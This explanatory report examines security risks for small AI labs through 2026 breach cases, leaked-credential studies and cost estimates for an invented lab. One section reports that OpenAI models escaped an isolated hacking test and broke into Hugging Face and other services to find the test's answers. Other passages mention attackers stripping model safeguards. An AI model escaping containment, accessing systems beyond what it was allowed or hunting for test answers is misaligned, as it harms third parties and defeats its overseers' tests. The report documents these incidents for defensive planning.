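The second breach began on October 23, when criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day an intruder used the provider to reach those machines and run an unauthorised job, which exposed more customer data, as Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. An unnamed source cited in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) said tens of thousands of files were involved, some containing customer data. Fireworks noticed the intrusion the same day, according to the Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). It later stopped customers from uploading and downloading some datasets themselves. Money and expert help did not prevent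 the second intrusion, which happened after Fireworks had been working with a security firm for about two weeks.

Several of Fireworks' customers were then breached too. Uber had set up a cloud store for Fireworks to work in, and on October 7 an attacker used Fireworks' credentials to copy images of driving licences from it. The breach exposed the records of more than 149,000 people, according to *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026). Uber had alerts on the store, but none went off because the credentials were valid, according to a filing by its lawyers quoted in ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. An alert can catch an attacker with valid credentials only if it is set to detect unusual behaviour, such as a very large download.

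Cursor, which makes coding software, had given Fireworks a key, and the attacker used it to open a store of old coding sessions, some of which contained other credentials. The attacker eventually used those credentials to replace a popular extension with a tampered copy, which stayed available for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. Notion, a workspace app, lost chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces, as Arghire (2026) reported in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*. Fireworks didn't notify Notion until November 2, nearly four weeks after finding the first breach. David warns that nobody has confirmed that one intrusion led to all three losses.

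### Zeabur, Railway and the trade in stolen keys

Fireworks was not an isolated case. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counted nine platforms for AI developers that had disclosed incidents that month. Read and McCarthy work for Wiz, which sells security products, but the companies disclosed the incidents themselves. By mid-November the list had grown to 15. In many of these attacks, the attackers wanted keys to AI models, which they can use at the owner's expense or sell. Security firms call this LLMjacking.

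The smallest victim with a detailed public record is Zeabur, a platform for running applications that started in 2022 and lists seven employees. *Vibe coding platform Zeabur collapses after back-to-back breaches expose 3.2M records* (Cybernews, 2026) describes two breaches. In August, an attacker got in through a customer's application running on the platform. Zeabur closed that route, changed passwords and made several improvements. Seven weeks later, an attacker got in again, this time with administrator credentials that Zeabur had stored in readable form. The attacker reached 321,810 accounts and more than 3.2 million stored settings, many of which contained customers' passwords and keys.

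Some administrator tokens had been valid since January 2024 and had no expiry date. Zeabur thinks the attacker may have stolen credentials in August and used them in October, though nobody has confirmed this. If so, the team of seven did most of the clean-up properly but did not revoke the credentials the attacker later used.

Within a week of the second breach, Zeabur announced that it would close by the end of the year. This is a counterexample to Ladish's observation that a company usually apologises, repairs the damage and carries on, though an imperfect one, because Zeabur's founder also blamed a system that had become too complex to maintain. One closure among 15 companies is not far from the one in ten that the earlier calculation assumed, but a single case can't establish a rate, and the other 14 have had only a few weeks to fail.

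Railway, another hosting platform, noticed its intruder much sooner. The attack began at 07:28 UTC on October 20, and engineers knew about it by 13:58, according to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026). Six and a half hours is fast for this field, but the intruder remained active until the next morning and obtained customers' stored settings from as many as 100,000 workspaces.

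The attacker who broke into Railway, an app hosting company, started with a flaw that nobody had known about, so installing updates promptly wouldn't have helped. The flaw exposed a credential meant for one narrow task, but another internal system also accepted it, which gave the attacker a copy of Railway's source code. The attacker then found an incorrect setting and, after that, a credential that could decrypt customers' secrets. iTnews reported in *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* that thieves ran up an estimated $740,000 in charges on stolen AI keys.

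Wiz traced two companies' keys after a theft of this kind and found that someone had tested each within 30 minutes, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). One key received about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, starting on the fourth day, and the other received about 1.7 million in 13 hours after a week. Together, these requests cost more than $100,000 at list prices.

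This only partly supports Shonaldmann's claim that thieves now use stolen credentials almost immediately. The thieves checked the keys at once, but a company that learned of the theft and replaced its keys within three days would have avoided nearly all the charges. Northflank, another of the platforms, learned of its breach from Wiz, and the unauthorised activity at Nvidia's Brev lasted from October 4 to 20.

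The founders of the invented lab estimated that a stolen computing key could cost them $350,000. That now looks reasonable, because Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and at that rate the lab could lose $350,000 over a long weekend. But the founders expected the key to leak from the lab itself, and a supplier could leak it just as easily.

### Hugging Face and Modal Labs

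In the July 2026 break-ins, an attacker uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, which started in 2016 and hosts models and datasets for much of the AI industry. The company's systems ran code hidden in the dataset, and the attacker then collected cloud credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The attacker wanted neither money nor secrets to sell. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole campaign to autonomous AI agents. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

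A few days later, OpenAI said that its own models had breached Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The models had escaped from a supposedly isolated test of their hacking skills. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

OpenAI later said that the incident had involved four accounts across four services, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). One of the other victims was Modal Labs, a New York company that rents out computing for AI work. OpenAI and Hugging Face didn't name Modal in their first reports, and the public learned of its involvement from journalists. Modal's chief technology officer told Fortune (2026) that the breach involved no flaw in Modal's own systems.

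An agent like this doesn't fit easily among the attackers a founder would normally list. It had no use for Hugging Face's money, and it would presumably have attacked a 25-person company just as readily if that company had held something relevant to the test. The founders would not have identified this threat by asking what each item is worth to a thief.

The incident also showed that AI models' safeguards can hinder defenders. Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 log entries to analyse and tried to use leading American models, but the safeguards treated their requests as if they came from attackers. The staff switched to GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, and ran it on their own machines, according to The Stack. A small lab with no security staff would depend even more on AI help, so it should find out in advance which model it can use.

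### Tampered code, open databases and leaked keys

A single tampered package can reach thousands of companies. In March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP put malicious code into LiteLLM, a tool that connects applications to AI models and is downloaded millions of times a day. The code collected credentials and was found and removed within hours, Fortune (2026) reported in an article about a security incident at Mercor, an AI startup. Lapsus$, a criminal group that had earlier stolen from Nvidia and Microsoft, said it had taken Mercor's data, but how it did so was unclear. A lab that waits two or three days before installing new package versions would not have installed the tampered one.

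Breaches can also start on one employee's computer. In April 2026, Vercel, which makes tools for web developers, disclosed a theft of customer data that had begun at Context.ai, according to SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users’ data* (2026). Context.ai sells an AI product that automates office tasks. Hudson Rock, a security firm, told The Stack that malware had stolen a Context.ai employee's work logins in February. The computer's browser history included downloads of cheats for the game Roblox, a common source of such malware. Hudson Rock believes the thief used those logins to reach Vercel, but it bases this on finding no other Context.ai infection in the period. The case closely resembles DasSarma's example of the infected document from a toy seller.

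Attackers don't always need to break in. In January 2025, Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese lab then less than two years old, without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz got in touch, but it isn't clear whether anyone else had found it first. That same month, DeepSeek had published some of the best open models in the world, with a staff that was probably below 200. A lab can be excellent at building models and still neglect basic security.

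Wiz found leaked credentials on GitHub at 65% of the AI companies it examined, which suggests that this kind of mistake is common. The study is useful because Wiz chose the companies before looking for leaks, whereas news reports cover companies that have already had an incident. However, the study measured exposure rather than theft, and its companies came from a Forbes list of prominent firms, which may attract more attention than an unknown lab would.

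### Staff who take secrets with them

The clearest cases of staff taking AI secrets come from large companies. In January 2026, a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. He had copied files to a personal account while working with Chinese startups, one of which he founded. xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI.

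These cases don't show that large companies suffer more theft by employees than small ones do. Google and xAI could search their logs, hire lawyers and spend months on a case. A lab of 25 that suspects a departing researcher may have no logs to search, and founders who need the next funding round have good reasons not to announce that a competitor has their methods. The cases therefore give little support to the invented lab's estimate of a 2% to 18% chance per year that its code is stolen, but they don't contradict it.

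### Whether anyone has stolen model weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review written by independent experts with the backing of many governments, said that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. That statement depends heavily on what counts as theft and as confirmation.

NovelAI is the most awkward case for the claim. The company was little more than a year old and sold AI tools for writing stories. In October 2022, just after launching an image generator, it announced that an intruder had got into its code repositories. The company mentioned proprietary software and source code in its statement, but the files that soon spread through file-sharing networks also included the image model's weights, which let hobbyists run the model at home without paying. The company had publicly confirmed the break-in and the weights were public, so only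 a strict reading of "confirmed" leaves this case out.

In January 2024, when the French lab Mistral was less than a year old, a version of one of its older models appeared online. Its chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had given the customer a copy, so the employee could leak it as an insider would, without breaking in. The invented lab can avoid this risk with its two pilot customers by running the model for them instead of giving them the file.

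Neither NovelAI nor Mistral closed. NovelAI released better image models, and Mistral later raised much larger sums. This supports Ladish's view that a lab can survive the theft of a model if it can train the next one. Models were improving so fast at the time that a stolen one lost its value within months, and this is probably still true.

The Fireworks breach came after the report's cut-off date. The company publicly said that criminals had reached "incomplete model weights" belonging to its customers. "Incomplete" might mean that training hadn't finished or that parts of the files were missing. The difference matters because a half-trained model can still run, while half a file may be nearly useless. Fireworks mostly works with open models, so some of these weights were probably adapted versions of models that anyone can download.

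The founders of the invented lab most fear that an outsider will copy their complete, unreleased model and give it to a competitor. Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft like this at any lab, but the thief would try to keep it quiet, and the victim might too.

### Whether old breach rates still hold

The founders based their estimates on surveys that ended in 2025 or earlier, and attackers have better tools now. The question is how much this matters to a small company.

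The most obvious change is that attacks are faster. Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Even 20,000 actions in 48 hours would average about seven a minute. A lab that waits until Monday morning to read its logs would find out only after the attack was over. Railway also described its defence as a "contest of agent speed", and said its attacker had used AI models with their safety restrictions removed, though it didn't publish the evidence.

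AI also lets a few people attack many targets. Amazon found that a small group, or possibly one person, had used ordinary commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in five weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026). The victims had simple passwords or no second login factor. This is bad news for companies that hoped they were too small to attack, but very cheap defences would probably have worked here.

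The most capable models can do much more. Axios reported that the OpenAI models behind the July break-ins included one the company had not yet released. According to Axios, the incident is evidence that models are getting better at long, complicated attacks, especially when someone has removed their safeguards. Criminals may have to wait for weaker or open models to catch up, but that has rarely taken long.

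None of this gives a new yearly rate, because nobody knows how many such developer platforms exist. Fifteen reported incidents in about a month. If there are 500 platforms, 3% had an incident that month, and a year at that pace would affect about 31% of them. If there are 5,000, the yearly figure would be about 3.5%, lower than Cyentia's estimate for small firms. October was also an unusually bad month, which is why people wrote about it.

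The founders can instead work out how much the rates would have to rise to change their decision. Their $0.6 million programme was not worth buying if the risk to the weights was only a tenth of their guess, because it would save $338,000 a year. At that lower risk, it would break even if every chance on their list rose by 78%. A rise of that size seems quite possible for leaked keys and unpatched software. It seems less likely for departing employees, who could already copy files without an AI agent.

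### What the cases have in common

| Case | First way in | What took the intruder further | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | Open database | Keys were in the database; no known use | Wiz |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Tampered package | Credentials on users' machines | Unclear, but within hours |
| Context.ai and Vercel, 2026 | Malware on an employee's computer, probably | Stolen work logins | Unclear |
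| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Malicious dataset | Stolen cloud credentials | Its own staff |
| Zeabur, October 2026 | Old administrator credentials | The same credentials | Unclear |
| Fireworks, October 6 | Internal credentials | Customers' stored keys | Fireworks |
| Railway, October 20 | Unknown software flaw | Credentials that could do too much | Its own engineers |
| Fireworks, October 24 | Cloud supplier | Access to research machines | Fireworks |

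Credentials appear in nearly every row. Even where the attacker began with a flaw, as at Hugging Face and Railway, stolen credentials made the breach much larger. The founders of the invented lab were therefore probably right to put logins and keys first. But a physical security key protects a person's login, and many of the stolen credentials belonged to programs. Giving each of those credentials few permissions and an expiry date helps more, and Zeabur and Railway each failed to do this somewhere.

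Fireworks, Vercel, Uber, Cursor and Notion all had security incidents that began at a supplier. A small lab can't inspect its suppliers very thoroughly, and even Uber, which has a cloud security team, didn't prevent its loss. But a lab can decide what each supplier holds. Cursor's stolen sessions were mostly from 2025, so deleting them on time would have left the thief with much less.

Exposed databases and wrong settings appear less often in the table, but they are the easiest to prevent. They are probably more common than the table suggests, since a company that finds its own database exposed normally closes it and tells no one.

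### What the cases can't show

Somebody noticed each of these attacks and told the public, which may not be true of most attacks. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal discussion forum in 2023 and took details of its technology. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, partly because no customer data was involved, and the story came out only the following year, according to Astera's *Внутренний онлайн-форум OpenAI был взломан хакерами в прошлом году* (2024), a Russian summary of New York Times reporting. If a company as famous as OpenAI could keep a theft quiet for a year, an obscure lab could probably do so indefinitely.

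This gap is largest for models and training methods, because copying them produces neither a legal notice nor a bill. There are many reports of stolen keys and very few of stolen weights, which may be partly because key theft is easier to notice.

News reports also leave out the companies where nothing happened. Hundreds of small labs may have shared passwords, old administrator accounts and logs that nobody reads, without ever having had an intruder. Without knowing how many such labs there are, the founders can't tell whether Zeabur was unlucky or typical.

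The cases also don't show whether starting security work early would have prevented the losses. The public accounts contain little about when each company hired its first security staff or how much it spent on security. To find out, a researcher would need to list small labs before anyone knew which of them would have a breach, record what protection each one had, and follow them for several years.

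## Which security work gets harder to add later

If a lab waits a year, some security work will be no harder, some will take much more effort, and some will come too late to help. Founders who put off security usually treat it all as a single job to start now or later.

Security debt is security work that is put off and will have to be done later, possibly with more effort. The term comes from technical debt, which programmers take on when they choose a quick solution they will have to improve. *Assessing Smart Contracts Security Technical Debts* (2021), a paper about programs that run on blockchains, divides technical debt into principal, the gap between the ideal decision and the actual one, and interest, the extra effort of closing that gap later. People can take on security debt by accident as well as on purpose, and unnoticed debt can build up into a serious risk, according to *A Taxonomy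 for Understanding the Security Technical Debts in Blockchain Based Systems* (2019). Zeabur's old administrator tokens, which had no expiry date, were probably accidental debt.

Growth alone doesn't make security work harder to add later. A lab that will need 150 managed laptops has to configure 150 of them whenever it starts. Waiting adds work only if configuring a laptop that someone already uses takes longer than configuring a new one. Delay also leaves the lab exposed, so a job that gets no harder can still be urgent.

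### Work that costs about the same later

A penetration test examines the systems a company has at the time of the test. The invented lab will pay more for one when it has 150 people, but buying one now wouldn't make the later test cheaper.

A security certificate is an outside auditor's statement that a company follows a recognised set of practices. It mainly reassures customers, so a lab gains little from having one before customers ask. But some audits cover several months of past records, so the lab should start keeping them before it promises anyone a certificate.

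Most written policies can wait too. A policy on lost laptops takes an afternoon to write whatever the company's size, and one written before the company has settled into a way of working will probably need rewriting. The exceptions are documents that people have to sign. A new employee will normally sign a confidentiality agreement on the first day, but someone who has just resigned has little reason to.

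### Work that grows with people and systems

Access rights grow faster than headcount because a growing lab adds both people and services. Suppose each of the lab's 25 people has an account on 15 services. Checking all 375 permissions at two minutes each takes about 13 hours. With 150 people on 25 services each, there are 3,750 permissions and checking them takes 125 hours, ten times as long for six times the staff. By then, people also rely on access they got by accident, so removing it may interrupt their work or start an argument.

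Credentials in code spread in a similar way. An engineer who pastes a key into a program shares it with everyone who can read the code, and colleagues may copy it into other programs. Deleting the line isn't enough. HashiCorp's *Manage leaked secrets* points out that the key stays in the code's history until someone removes it. The lab has to issue a new key and find every program that uses the old one, because any program it misses will stop working.

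Device management is easiest to add before the lab hands over a laptop. Later, an administrator has to save the user's files, wipe the machine and set it up again while the user waits. Personal laptops are harder, because the lab may have no right to wipe them.

Connecting a system to the lab's central logs takes about the same time whenever somebody does it, although a lab that has forgotten some of its systems must find them first. But a lab can't recover records it never kept, so if it turns on logging in December, it can't use the logs to find out who copied the model weights in June.

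### Losses that no later work can undo

If someone steals a model's weights, the lab can't undo the theft by changing its passwords, because the thief will still have the model. The loss may shrink as better models appear.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that insights can leak with even less effort, sometimes in a brief conversation. A court might order a former employee not to use a method, but the lab would first have to discover the leak and prove it.

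A badly vetted early employee can cause both kinds of loss. The first 25 people at a company usually get broad access and often set up the systems that later staff use. If the lab starts checking backgrounds only when it reaches 100 people, it may discover a problem with an early employee, but it can't take back what that person has already read or copied. Two hours of identity checks and reference calls for each of the 125 new hires would cost about $37,500 over the year. These checks should catch some invented CVs and undisclosed conflicts of interest, but they wouldn't stop a spy with a well-prepared story.

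The lab therefore needs these protections before it has something to lose. It should call a candidate's references, for example, before making an offer.

### Whether late fixes cost 100 times more

Software engineers often say that a problem can cost up to 100 times more to fix late than early. If that were true of security, founders would have to do almost all of their security work right away.

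In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced nearly every citation they found for the claim that delayed issues are harder to resolve to Barry Boehm's 1981 textbook and related work. The textbook's data came from large systems at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs in the 1970s, when some programmers still used punch cards. A later paper listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only the textbook contained data from real projects.

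Menzies and his co-authors then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had timed their work and recorded when they made and fixed each mistake. A typical coding mistake took 10 minutes to fix at the first review and 13 minutes during system testing, one of the last stages. For a typical mistake in the requirements, the time rose from 13 minutes to 24. All but one of these differences were too small or too uncertain to count as real effects. The exception was that planning mistakes took three times as long to fix when the developers first tested their code as they did at the earliest review.

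These projects resemble work at a small lab in some ways. The median team had six people, and the median project lasted about two months. But Menzies and colleagues looked only at fixes made before delivery, and much of a lab's security debt is in systems that people already use. They didn't study security separately or account for how serious each mistake was. All the teams also followed the Team Software Process, a method that trains developers to catch mistakes early, and a lab rushing towards a launch may be less disciplined.

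The researchers think delay may still make fixes more expensive in very large systems, in badly run projects, and where a team has to change the basic architecture. A lab's architectural decisions include whether each customer's files get separate storage and whether the public service shares a network with the training machines. Those decisions deserve early attention. For other work, founders should distrust any general multiplier for the cost of delay and estimate each job separately.

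### Leaked credentials that nobody replaces

The evidence about credentials is more direct. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) tracked passwords and keys that developers had accidentally published on GitHub in 2022 and that worked when the company found them. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026, so fewer than one in ten of those working at the start of that year had stopped working by the end. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such leaks, and many of the owners may be hobbyists who have forgotten their projects.

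GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of internal company code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. People are probably less careful when they expect only colleagues to read the code.

For *Keys on Doormats* (2026), Demir, Vekaria and colleagues searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working credentials for 14 services, exposed for an average of 12 months. That average probably overstates how long a typical leak lasts, because a search on any given date is more likely to find a long leak than a short one. Two weeks after the researchers warned the owners, the number of credentials visible on the sites had halved, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%. Anyone who had copied the credentials earlier could still use most of them.

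After almost six months, 56% of the credentials still worked, and many had reappeared on the websites, probably by accident. Demir and colleagues suggest some owners thought deleting a key was enough, while others used the same key for several purposes and would have found it hard to replace. GitGuardian similarly thinks teams leave old keys alone because replacing them might break a running service.

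But many companies do replace their keys. Of the 1,515 exposed Amazon cloud keys that Demir and colleagues found, only 283 still worked, and the figures for OpenAI keys were similar. GitGuardian's 64% excludes keys that had already stopped working when it found them, so both results can be right.

Both studies show that people who don't fix a leak soon often never fix it, which is another reason to give keys an expiry date and few permissions. Demir and colleagues found one exposed GitHub token that gave access to 3,496 code repositories. Neither study measured whether replacing a key takes more effort as the key gets older.

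### What a year's delay would add at the invented lab

The following figures are guesses for a lab that grows from 25 to 150 people and either does each job along the way or leaves them all until the end of the year.

| Job | Hours if done during growth | Hours if done at 150 people |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops and logins for 125 new people | 250 | 500 |
| Access rights | 13 | 125 |
| 260 new keys used by programs | 43 | 260 |
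| Connecting 10 new systems to the logs | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 326 | 905 |

Under the table's assumptions, a laptop takes four hours to set up later instead of two now, and a key takes an hour instead of ten minutes. Waiting would then add 579 hours of work, worth about $87,000 at $150 an hour.

Waiting a year would also save this lab about $67,000 in subscriptions and upkeep, out of the $147,000 that the baseline measures cost in their first year. It would still have to pay the other $80,000, for setup and security keys. On these guesses, waiting costs the lab about $20,000 more than it saves, even if nobody attacks it.

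If delay adds no work, waiting saves the full $67,000. The founders estimated the lab's own expected losses at $855,000 a year, so the baseline would need to prevent 8% of them to justify starting a year earlier. That is about half the 17% needed when the founders count the baseline's whole cost.

A lab that may close has a better reason to wait, because it might never have to do the postponed work. If the lab has a one-in-three chance of closing by the end of the year and delay adds no extra work, waiting saves about $94,000 on average. The baseline would then need to prevent 11% of the losses, which is still a modest share.

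### Hiring takes months

Somebody has to do this work, and hiring them takes time. Suppose a lab starts looking for a security employee when it has 50 people, takes five months to hire one, and the new employee needs another three months to become effective. The lab will have grown for eight months by then.

The lab has 50 people and expects to grow sixfold in a year. If it grows by the same percentage each month, it will have 50 × 6^(8/12), or about 165 people, eight months after the search begins, when the new employee becomes effective. About 115 of them will have joined during those eight months, each with a laptop, accounts and probably some access to the model.

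A firm that grows by 50% a year grows by a factor of 1.5^(8/12), or about 1.31, in the same eight months. If it also starts looking for someone when it has 50 people, it will have about 65 by the time the new employee is effective. A rule based only on headcount therefore leaves the faster-growing firm with a much larger backlog, even though both firms take equally long to hire.

The result depends partly on how the lab grows. If it adds about ten people every month rather than a fixed percentage, it will have about 133 people after the eight months, still far more than 50. Under percentage growth, the lab needed to start looking when it had 15 people to have an effective person in place at 50. If it starts today, with 25 people, it will have about 83 by the time that person is effective.

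Surveys suggest that five months is a reasonable, though perhaps slightly optimistic, assumption for hiring an experienced security person. ISACA (2025) found that 39% of respondents needed three to six months to fill security jobs above entry level, and SANS Institute reports that 55% of senior hires take six months or longer. FutureCIO's *Navigating the global cybersecurity staff shortfall* cites a Kaspersky survey in which 36% of companies said senior posts took almost a year or more to fill, while 42% said junior posts took one to three months. All three organisations sell training or security products, and their surveys aren't specifically about small AI labs. A founder can approve an offer the same day, but a little-known lab may attract fewer candidates.

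The three months for a new hire to become effective is a guess. The next table keeps it fixed and varies the time needed to hire, again starting the search when the lab has 50 people.

| Months to hire | Months until effective | Size of the invented lab | Size of the firm growing 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 122 | 61 |
| 5 | 8 | 165 | 65 |
| 6 | 9 | 192 | 68 |
| 12 | 15 | 470 | 83 |

The last figure for the lab is unrealistic, since few companies could keep growing sixfold a year for that long. But even with the fastest search, the lab would have 122 people before its security employee is effective. A founder can reduce the risk by starting the search early, which commits little money until someone accepts the job. Moving an existing engineer into the job would avoid the search. This is a common route into security. Among ISACA's respondents, 46% said more than half of their security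 staff had come from other fields.

Some defences take even longer to prepare than a hire. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies to start preparing secure buildings, staff screening and supplier checks if they may need the third level of protection or higher within several years. At the top level, construction and official approval can take years. Most small labs don't need to start work on secure buildings, but one that expects to train a dangerous model should find out how long these preparations take before it sets a training date.

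### What acting early costs

Early security work can also slow research, and the cost of strict controls rises with the number of people they cover. Suppose the controls take 30 minutes of each person's working day. For 25 people, that is about 2,875 hours a year, worth $431,000, which is half of the lab's own expected losses. If the controls apply only to the five people who work directly with the weights, the cost falls to about $86,000. A small lab should therefore apply its strictest rules to a few machines and the people who use them.

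The most detailed account of how strict controls affect research comes from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At the third level of protection for insights, researchers can't use personal devices or removable drives for AI work, and the company controls copying and screenshots. The fourth level includes:

- requiring two or more people to be present for access to the most sensitive insights
- allowing remote work only from approved places
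- reviewing what staff publish and post on social media
- forbidding AI coding assistants that run on outside machines

The last of these could be especially hard on a small lab whose engineers rely on outside coding assistants. At the fifth level, all work on insights takes place at approved sites, possibly with living quarters for the staff. Nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

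Nobody measured how much research would slow down. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed that strong protection was costly and might be necessary, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified the costs at particular companies. Stelling and colleagues quote one large developer's policy, which says the "costs to innovation" of going beyond the second level are probably not warranted even for models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, partly because society may be able to adapt to a leak.

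Too much friction can also make security worse. HashiCorp warns that people work around the approved process for getting a key when it is too difficult, such as when it involves a long approval procedure. If a researcher has to wait two days for access to a file, a colleague may send it over chat, which creates another copy for the lab to find later. Founders should treat such workarounds as a sign that the approved process is too slow.

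Young companies soon replace their systems, but securing a short-lived system can still be worth the money. Suppose an engineer spends 120 hours tightening permissions on a training cluster, at a cost of $18,000, and the lab abandons the cluster six months later. If the lab's expected loss from theft of the weights over those six months is $225,000, the work pays for itself by reducing that loss by at least 8%. The same effort on a cluster that holds only test data would probably be wasted. Where the risks are similar, a lab should favour work that will outlast any one system, such as securing company laptops and setting up single sign-on.

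Early secrecy can also damage habits of open discussion. In a team of 25, someone working on data may notice a mistake in the training code, and two people may discover over lunch that they are solving the same problem. A lab that divides its research into compartments too soon loses many of these exchanges. But openness also makes researchers easier to deceive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that researchers value collaboration, so they may answer a stranger whose questions seem like ordinary professional interest.

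Habits are also harder to change in a larger company. The first 25 people will set an example for the next 125, and staff used to reading everything may see a new restriction as a sign of distrust. The lab can keep most internal discussion open and agree on a short list of methods that nobody describes to outsiders.

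## Who bears the loss when a small lab is breached

A founder deciding whether to put off security work usually compares its price with what a breach would cost the company. Customers and other people outside the company may lose more, and they have no part in the decision.

A theft that is very bad for the public can cost the company almost nothing. Ladish expected OpenAI to survive the theft of GPT-4's weights, but he told Filan that the theft would be "bad for the world". A company that can survive a theft has some reason to prevent one, but a stronger reason to keep building and selling more powerful models. Filan pointed out that if North Korea stole the weights, OpenAI might lose no revenue at all, because nobody there was going to pay for the model anyway.

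The thief can also remove the model's safeguards. Ladish and his colleagues removed the safety training from two of Meta's Llama 2 models, the larger with 70 billion parameters, for no more than a couple of hundred dollars each.

Economists call this kind of loss an external cost because part of it falls on someone other than the person or company whose choice caused it. In the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in older industries. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. If thieves or saboteurs caused a disaster there, the neighbours could suffer far more than the owner, so the owner has too little reason to pay for enough security.

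### What the lab would pay and what others would want

Suppose a breach would cost the invented lab $2 million and other people $20 million, with $4 million of that falling on the two pilot customers and $16 million on people whose records those customers hold. This could happen if an intruder found customers' keys at the lab and used them to enter the customers' own systems, as may have happened after the Fireworks breach.

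The table uses the earlier figures of an 11% yearly risk and a $0.6 million programme that removes three quarters of it.

| Whose losses count | Loss from a breach | Expected loss the programme prevents each year | Worth $600,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's | $2 million | $165,000 | No |
| The lab's and its customers' | $6 million | $495,000 | No |
| Everybody's | $22 million | $1,815,000 | Yes |

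A founder who counts only the lab's losses should pay at most $165,000 a year for this programme, while one who counts everybody's could justify paying eleven times as much. The programme is worth its cost to the lab only if the yearly risk of a breach is above 40%, but a risk of 3.6% is enough to justify it when everybody's losses are included.

The same gap appears with the cheaper baseline, which costs $147,000. It would have to remove 67% of the risk to justify that cost if only the lab's losses are counted, but only 6% if everyone's losses are counted. Founders who postpone it may therefore be making a decision that is reasonable for the company but bad for other people.

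The second row of the table shows that the lab wouldn't buy the programme even if it had to repay customers every dollar they lost.

### Whether small labs hold anything that dangerous

Many founders would reply that their model couldn't hurt anyone much. Ladish accepted part of this argument when he and Filan discussed open models. He agreed that a model should be judged by what it lets people do that would otherwise be impossible or much harder. If thieves steal a model that is no better than a free one, the public loses almost nothing.

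This is probably true of most small labs' weights. The lab's choice also doesn't always conflict with the public interest. With the figures above, the programme is worth buying for society as a whole only if other people would lose more than about $5.3 million. Below that, waiting costs less overall, although the people who lose something may disagree.

A small lab holds things worth stealing besides its model. A stolen password, for example, is just as useful to a thief whether the model is brilliant or mediocre. Zeabur was tiny, but its second breach exposed many of its customers' passwords and keys.

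A small model trained on specialised biological data might also be an exception, because it could be dangerous in that area even if it is weak at everything else. Ladish also worries that someone less careful could use stolen training code to build a more powerful system than the code's owners had chosen to build. That concern applies to a small lab only if it has discovered something the leading companies don't know.

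### Customers, questionnaires and SOC 2

Customers can make a lab take their potential losses into account by refusing to sign a contract until it protects their files. Larger customers often send a security questionnaire, which might include questions about who can open the files and how quickly the lab closes the accounts of people who leave.

The lab fills in the answers itself, and experience elsewhere suggests that customers shouldn't rely on them. The US Department of Defense used to let its contractors vouch for their own security. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found missing second login factors and poor handling of known flaws, according to Mitch and colleagues. American health regulators also relied mainly on self-assessment at first. When they began audits, they found that many organisations lacked basic protection for patients' electronic records.

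Many customers therefore ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. Every report covers security, and the company can add other subjects, such as confidentiality or privacy. A Type I report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. To test this, the auditor might pick ten former employees and check when the company closed each one's accounts.

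A favourable audit report may not cover a lab's training machines or weights, because the lab defines the system that the auditor examines and can limit it to the service its customers use. Customers may not mind, since the weights aren't theirs.

Audit results also go out of date quickly. If the audit covers the invented lab's next six months, the lab will grow from 25 to about 85 people in that period, and customers may still be relying on the report when the lab has 150. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes to an AI system can make some audit findings misleading within days or weeks. They also cite the Enron and Wirecard financial scandals, which showed the danger of auditors depending on a few large clients for their income. Their paper is about the most advanced AI companies, but a small lab also chooses and pays its SOC 2 auditor.

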